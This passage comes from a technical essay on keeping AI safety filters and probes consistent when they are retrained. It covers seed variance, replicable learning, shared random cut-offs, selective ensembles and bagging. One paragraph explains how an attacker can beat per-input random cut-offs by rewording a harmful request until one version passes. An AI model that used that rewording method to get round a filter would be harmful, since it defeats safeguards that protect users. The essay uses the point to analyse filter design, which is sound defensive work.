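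The developer can also leave the probe alone and translate the new model's internal states into the old model's. To do this, the developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map between the two sets of vectors. In Duan's tests, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, judged by AUROC. But Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on their nine first-phase comparisons, and the false-positive rate often stayed far from its target. It was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine comparisons with one kind of map and in six with the other, so the developer still has to check the threshold after this repair.

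### Probes trained with different seeds

Retraining a probe can also change the random seed. This should hardly matter for a regularised linear probe, because its training objective has a single minimum. Different seeds can produce different probes when the probe has hidden layers or learns how much weight to give each token.

Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs with 100 seeds. They measured a weighted average of error rates in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The table compares three seeds: the one with the median validation error, the one with the lowest validation error, and the one that performed best on the test data.

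| Probe design | Test error, median seed | Test error, seed chosen by validation | Test error, best seed in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Attention within short windows | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |

As expected, the linear probe's error varied least across seeds. For the attention probe, the median seed had twice the test error of the best seed, and choosing the seed with the lowest validation error closed little of that gap. Validation error was a weak guide to test error because the test prompts were deliberately different from the validation prompts, as new traffic often is.

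The weighted errors of the median and best attention probes differ by two percentage points, so the two probes must disagree on at least 2% of prompts under the same weighting. The true figure could be much higher.

Kramár and colleagues recommend training probes with many random seeds and keeping the one with the lowest validation error. Averaging the scores of all 100 probes would probably give more stable decisions. Running them all would still take less than a hundredth of the compute that the language model filter needs. Averaging wouldn't prevent changes caused by a new base model, because all the probes would read the same altered internal states.

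## The cost of guaranteeing the same decision

Averaging many probes makes decisions steadier, but it doesn't by itself guarantee a limit on how often they will change. The theory of replicability starts from the strictest guarantee, that retraining almost always produces an identical classifier.

### Identical classifiers

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call a training algorithm $A$ reproducible, or in later work replicable, if for every population

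$$P[\,A(S_1; r) = A(S_2; r)\,] \ge 1 - \rho$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent training samples, $r$ is a string of random bits that both runs share, and $\rho$ is the permitted failure rate. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) compares the shared bits to a training seed, which a developer can reuse.

Reusing the seed of an ordinary network doesn't achieve replicability, because changing even one bit of a starting weight produces a different network. The algorithm has to use the shared random bits to cancel out small differences between samples. Suppose the share of prompts written in English is 61.1% in one sample and 61.3% in another. Both runs divide the scale into intervals four percentage points wide, starting from the same random point, and report the midpoint of the interval that contains their estimate. The reports differ only if a boundary falls between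 61.1% and 61.3%, which has a probability of 0.2/4, or 5%.

Rounding makes each report less accurate, by up to two points here. A developer who wants narrower intervals needs more precise estimates, and therefore more data. Impagliazzo and colleagues calculate how many tosses it takes to decide whether a coin lands heads with probability at least $1/2 + \tau$ or at most $1/2 - \tau$. Ordinary methods need about $1/\tau^2$ tosses, while a replicable method needs about $1/(\tau^2\rho^2)$, which is 400 times as many when $\rho$ is 5%.

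### Why a cut-off on a line is already too hard

Suppose each input is a single number and is harmful if it is at or above an unknown cut-off. Ordinary learning is easy, because any cut-off between the highest benign example and the lowest harmful one will do. Two training samples might lead to cut-offs of 0.4998 and 0.5003, giving classifiers that agree on nearly all inputs but aren't identical.

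Rounding doesn't solve the problem, because the population is unknown and all its inputs could lie between two neighbouring grid points. A finer grid would also fail for a population packed into an even smaller interval.

The impossibility proof relies on differential privacy, which requires that changing one training example hardly changes the probability of any result. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stability is Stable* how to turn a replicable algorithm into a differentially private one. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) had already proved that no differentially private algorithm can learn cut-offs on an infinite line, in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*.

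Alon and colleagues first find a large set of positions on which the decision about an input depends almost entirely on how many training examples lie below it. An accurate algorithm mostly passes inputs near the bottom and flags those near the top. With $m$ examples, the probability of a flag must therefore jump by at least about $1/(4m)$ somewhere between two neighbouring ranks. The jump occurs at a training example and moves when that example moves, so the classifier reveals where the example is. If the line is long enough, this reveals more about the example than a private algorithm is permitted to reveal.

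*Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners* (Blondal, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a direct proof that doesn't use privacy. The proof implies that an algorithm with high accuracy on every population can't guarantee returning any one classifier even 1% of the time.

Both results apply to every class of classifiers with infinite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the length of the longest game in which an opponent can declare every guess wrong while remaining consistent with some classifier in the class. The game never ends for cut-offs because, as *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) explains, the opponent can always ask about the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still lie.

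Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the impossibility is less absolute in practice. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye note in *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2026) that about $(\log |H|)^2$ examples are enough to choose replicably from a finite set $H$ of classifiers. For cut-offs stored as 64-bit numbers, that is roughly $64^2$, or 4,000 examples, ignoring constant factors and the extra examples needed for accuracy. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the same formula gives about $10^{20}$ examples.

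Replicable learning is also possible for linear classifiers with a margin, meaning that no input lies close to the boundary. Impagliazzo and colleagues give an algorithm for this case, but with 1,000 features, a margin of 0.1, and both the error and $\rho$ set to 5%, their bound on the number of examples is about $5 \times 10^{18}$, even ignoring constant factors. Fewer may be enough, but real traffic has inputs close to the boundary, so it doesn't meet the algorithm's condition.

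### The same decision on any one input

A user cares whether the filter treats their own prompt the same way after retraining, not whether the two classifiers are identical everywhere. Hopkins and colleagues define pointwise replicability accordingly. For every population and every fixed input $x$,

$$P[\,A(S_1; r)(x) \ne A(S_2; r)(x)\,] < \rho$$

Expected churn averaged over traffic is also below $\rho$. The same limit holds for harmful prompts alone, however rare they are. If an attacker chooses a prompt because the current filter passes it, the limit doesn't hold, since that choice depends on the random bits. The limit also requires both training samples to come from the same population, so it doesn't cover an update for a new threat.

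Approximate replicability, a second relaxation, requires churn to be at most $\gamma$ in all but a fraction $\rho$ of retrainings. This is a weaker safeguard against rare harms. If 1% of traffic is harmful and $\gamma$ is 1%, every decision on harmful prompts could change without exceeding the limit.

### A shared random cut-off

The core of the pointwise algorithm works with any training method:

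1. Train $T$ models, each on its own fresh sample.
2. For input $x$, calculate the share of models that flag it.
3. Use the shared random bits to draw a cut-off for $x$, uniformly between 0 and 1.
4. Flag $x$ if the share is at least as high as the cut-off.

After retraining, the developer uses the new models but keeps the old cut-offs. Suppose 62% of the old models and 58% of the new ones flag a prompt. The decision changes only if the cut-off lies between 0.58 and 0.62, which has a 4% probability. If the shares are 51% and 49%, the probability is 2%, whereas the decision under a majority vote would certainly change.

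To see how many models this takes, let $p$ be the probability that a newly trained model flags the input. The probability of a changed decision is the expected distance between the two shares, $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$:

$$E\,|\hat p_1 - \hat p_2| \le \sqrt{2\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{T}} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2T}}$$

By this formula, 200 models are enough for a 5% limit in the voting step. The full algorithm has other sources of disagreement, and Hopkins and colleagues say it uses on the order of $1/\rho^2$ models. Ignoring constant factors, that is 400 models for a 5% limit and 10,000 for a 1% limit.

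The table compares churn between two single models, two majority votes and two filters with shared cut-offs. In the last two columns, each filter uses 401 models.

| Chance that a model flags the input | Single models | Majority vote | Shared cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.8% |
| 52% | 50% | 33% | 2.8% |
| 55% | 50% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 60% | 48% | below 0.01% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 18% | near zero | 1.7% |

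The shared cut-off has much lower churn than a majority vote on the closest cases and slightly higher churn on the rest. If most inputs get nearly unanimous votes, a majority vote could well have lower churn overall. The advantage of the shared cut-off is that its limit on churn holds for every input and population.

Using a random cut-off also loses some accuracy. If 80% of the models catch a harmful prompt, a majority vote always flags it, but a random cut-off misses it 20% of the time. The expected error rate is therefore the average of the individual models' error rates, without the improvement that voting often brings.

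Separate cut-offs for each input also help attackers. Suppose 90% of the models flag a harmful request however the user words it. A majority vote would block every wording, but with separate cut-offs each new wording gets a new cut-off and has a 10% chance of passing, so at least one of ten wordings passes 65% of the time.

### Frequent inputs

When traffic consists of many different inputs, the random effects of separate cut-offs mostly average out, but they may not if a few inputs are very common. Suppose two harmful prompts make up all the traffic, half the models catch only the first, and the other half catch only the second. Every model has a 50% error rate, but because the two prompts have independent cut-offs, the filter misses both a quarter of the time. An anonymous reviewer sent Hopkins and colleagues an example of this kind, which exposed a mistake in an earlier version of their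 proof.

To solve this, the algorithm treats common inputs separately. It estimates how often each input occurs and counts the input as common if the estimate exceeds another shared random cut-off. For each common input, it estimates the correct decision directly from the labelled copies, using a replicable version of the coin test. If the permitted excess error is $\alpha$, an input counts as common when it makes up at least roughly $\alpha^2$ of traffic, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 0.25% when $\alpha$ is 5%. In a chatbot, few inputs other than greetings might be that common.

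### What the guarantee costs

Training the models takes fresh data as well as computing time. The VC dimension, $d$, is the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It is about 1,000 for a linear probe with 1,000 features. Ordinary training to within 5% ($\alpha = 0.05$) of the best possible error then needs on the order of $d/\alpha^2$, or 400,000 examples. With a 5% limit on changed decisions ($\rho = 0.05$), the main term becomes $d/(\rho^2\alpha^2)$, or 160 million examples. Handling common inputs adds a term of $1/(\rho^2\alpha^4)$, or 64 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

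No algorithm can avoid the main term. Hopkins and colleagues prove a matching lower bound by hiding a coin problem among $d$ inputs that all look equally uncertain. Only about one example in $d$ concerns the hidden coin, and solving the coin problem replicably takes about $1/(\rho^2\alpha^2)$ tosses. It is still unknown whether the additional term is necessary. The lower bound applies to the hardest populations, so a filter with few close decisions may need much less data.

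Every model must also run on every input. This is practical for linear probes, but hardly for 400 copies of a guard model with billions of parameters. A developer could divide one dataset among the models, but 100,000 examples would leave only 250 for each. The guarantee wouldn't cover bootstrap samples, because they aren't fresh samples.

Guaranteeing the same decision also requires retrainings to share random bits. If annotators label a prompt harmful with probability $q$, an accurate filter must almost always pass it when $q$ is near 0 and flag it when $q$ is near 1. For a given training set size, the probability of a flag changes continuously with $q$, so it is exactly 50% at some value of $q$. At that value, two retrainings without shared random bits disagree half the time. More data narrows the range of $q$ where they often disagree but can't eliminate it. Hopkins and colleagues show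 that shared randomness is necessary for approximate replicability too.

### Whether the decision is still arbitrary

Gomez and colleagues compare a classifier whose decisions depend on the random seed to a judge who flips a coin, and they attribute the harm to the randomness itself. With a shared cut-off, the random choice is made in advance, so users can expect the same decision on a post after most retrainings.

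But each post's cut-off is still random and unrelated to its content. If 60% of the models flag each of two similar posts, one with a cut-off of 0.3 comes down and one with a cut-off of 0.8 stays up. A majority vote would remove both. Separate cut-offs therefore make decisions more consistent over time but less consistent between similar posts. People who think moderation must follow rules would hardly consider this an improvement.

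A developer could instead draw one random cut-off for all inputs. The limit on changed decisions for any fixed input would be the same, but a cut-off of 0.02 would flag everything that at least 2% of the models flag. Drawing the cut-off from between 0.4 and 0.6 prevents this. The filter is then wrong only when at least 40% of the models are wrong, so its error rate is at most 2.5 times their average. The exact cut-off is still arbitrary, but it is the same for every post, so posts flagged by the same share of models get the same decision.

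The drawback is more churn in close cases. When the shares are 51% and 49%, the decision changes 10% of the time instead of 2%. Restoring the old limit for every input would take 25 times as many models.

### Abstaining when the vote is close

A filter can use far fewer models if it is allowed to abstain. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) train several models with different seeds and apply a statistical test to their votes. The ensemble returns the winning label only if a fair coin would rarely produce such a lopsided vote, and otherwise abstains. At the usual 5% significance level, at least nine of ten models must agree, or 15 of 20. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote isn't enough to pass the test.

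They prove that, for any input, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a label other than the one most training runs would give. Two independent ensembles are much less likely to make opposite decisions. For a yes/no filter with ten models, the probability of this is highest when each model has a 50% chance of flagging the input, and even then it is about 0.02%.

In experiments on seven financial, medical and image datasets, single models trained with different seeds gave conflicting labels on between 3.7% and 57% of test cases. Selective ensembles of ten or more models never contradicted each other. With ten models, they abstained on 29% of cases in a small credit dataset and on 2.6% to 5.9% in the other six. With 20 models, they abstained on 16.5% of cases in the credit dataset and on 1.4% to 3.6% in the others.

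Toxicity classifiers might need to abstain more often. The 35 ToxiGen runs gave conflicting decisions on 34% of texts, and two runs disagreed on an average of 24% of those. If the runs split 14% to 86% on every contested text, an ensemble of 20 would abstain on about 2% of all texts. The same average disagreement would result if one run differed from the rest on 59% of the contested texts and the runs split evenly on the other 41%, but the ensemble would then abstain on about 13% of all texts.

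The guarantee covers only the kinds of variation present among the models in the ensemble. If the models differ only in their seeds, it doesn't cover retraining on new data. Abstentions can also differ between ensembles. If each model has a 10% chance of flagging an input, an ensemble of ten passes it 74% of the time and abstains 26% of the time, so for two ensembles, one passes it and the other abstains 39% of the time. Black and colleagues bound the rate of all differences, including these, at twice the sum of the test level and the abstention rate, or 16% when these are 5% and 3%.

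### Bagging and the inflated argmax

*Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* combines averaging with a rule that can return more than one label. The first step is bagging, which earlier experiments showed can reduce churn. Its stability theorem holds for any training method with scores between 0 and 1. Suppose each model learns from a random half of the $n$ training examples. Let $s(x)$ be the average score over all possible halves, and $s_{-i}(x)$ the average after deleting example $i$ and keeping the subsets the same size. Then for every training set and every input,

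$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(s(x) - s_{-i}(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{n}{n-1}$$

Deleting an example changes the average score only to the extent that the models' scores depend on whether that example was in their training data. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, which limits how strongly they can depend on many examples at once, so at most about $1/(4t^2)$ examples can move the average by $t$ or more. For $t = 0.05$, that is about 100 examples, or 0.1% of a training set of 100,000.

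A single example can still change the average score a lot. If every model trained on it scores an input 1 and every other model scores it 0, the average is 0.5, and deleting the example lowers it to 0. With a finite number of models, the average also has some random error.

The second step replaces the argmax, which picks the highest-scoring label, with the inflated argmax, which returns every label that would be a clear winner after a small change in the scores. It can therefore return several labels when the scores are close. For a yes/no filter with a threshold of 0.5, it returns both labels when the score is within $t/2$ of 0.5. Two scores less than $t$ apart can't lie on opposite sides of this band, so one can't give only "yes" while the other gives only "no".

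With $t = 0.05$, the band runs from 0.475 to 0.525. For any input, at least 99.9% of the training examples could each be deleted on its own without turning a clear flag into a clear pass, or the reverse. This guarantee needs no assumptions about the population, but it covers only the loss of one example, not retraining on an entirely new sample.

### Sending abstentions to review

Abstentions and double labels are useful only if someone can resolve them. A platform that receives ten million posts a day and abstains on 2% of them would have to review 200,000 a day. A chatbot usually has to answer within seconds, so its developer needs a default, such as refusing whenever the filter abstains.

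With such a default, the filter makes only yes/no decisions, and the instability returns at a different vote count. An ensemble of 20 models would refuse a prompt unless at least 15 of them passed it. If each model has a 25% chance of flagging the prompt, the ensemble lets it through 62% of the time, and two ensembles disagree 47% of the time.

If the platform stores each human reviewer's decision and applies it whenever the same post appears again, the post gets the same decision after every retraining. The reviewer can also give the post's author a reason for the decision.
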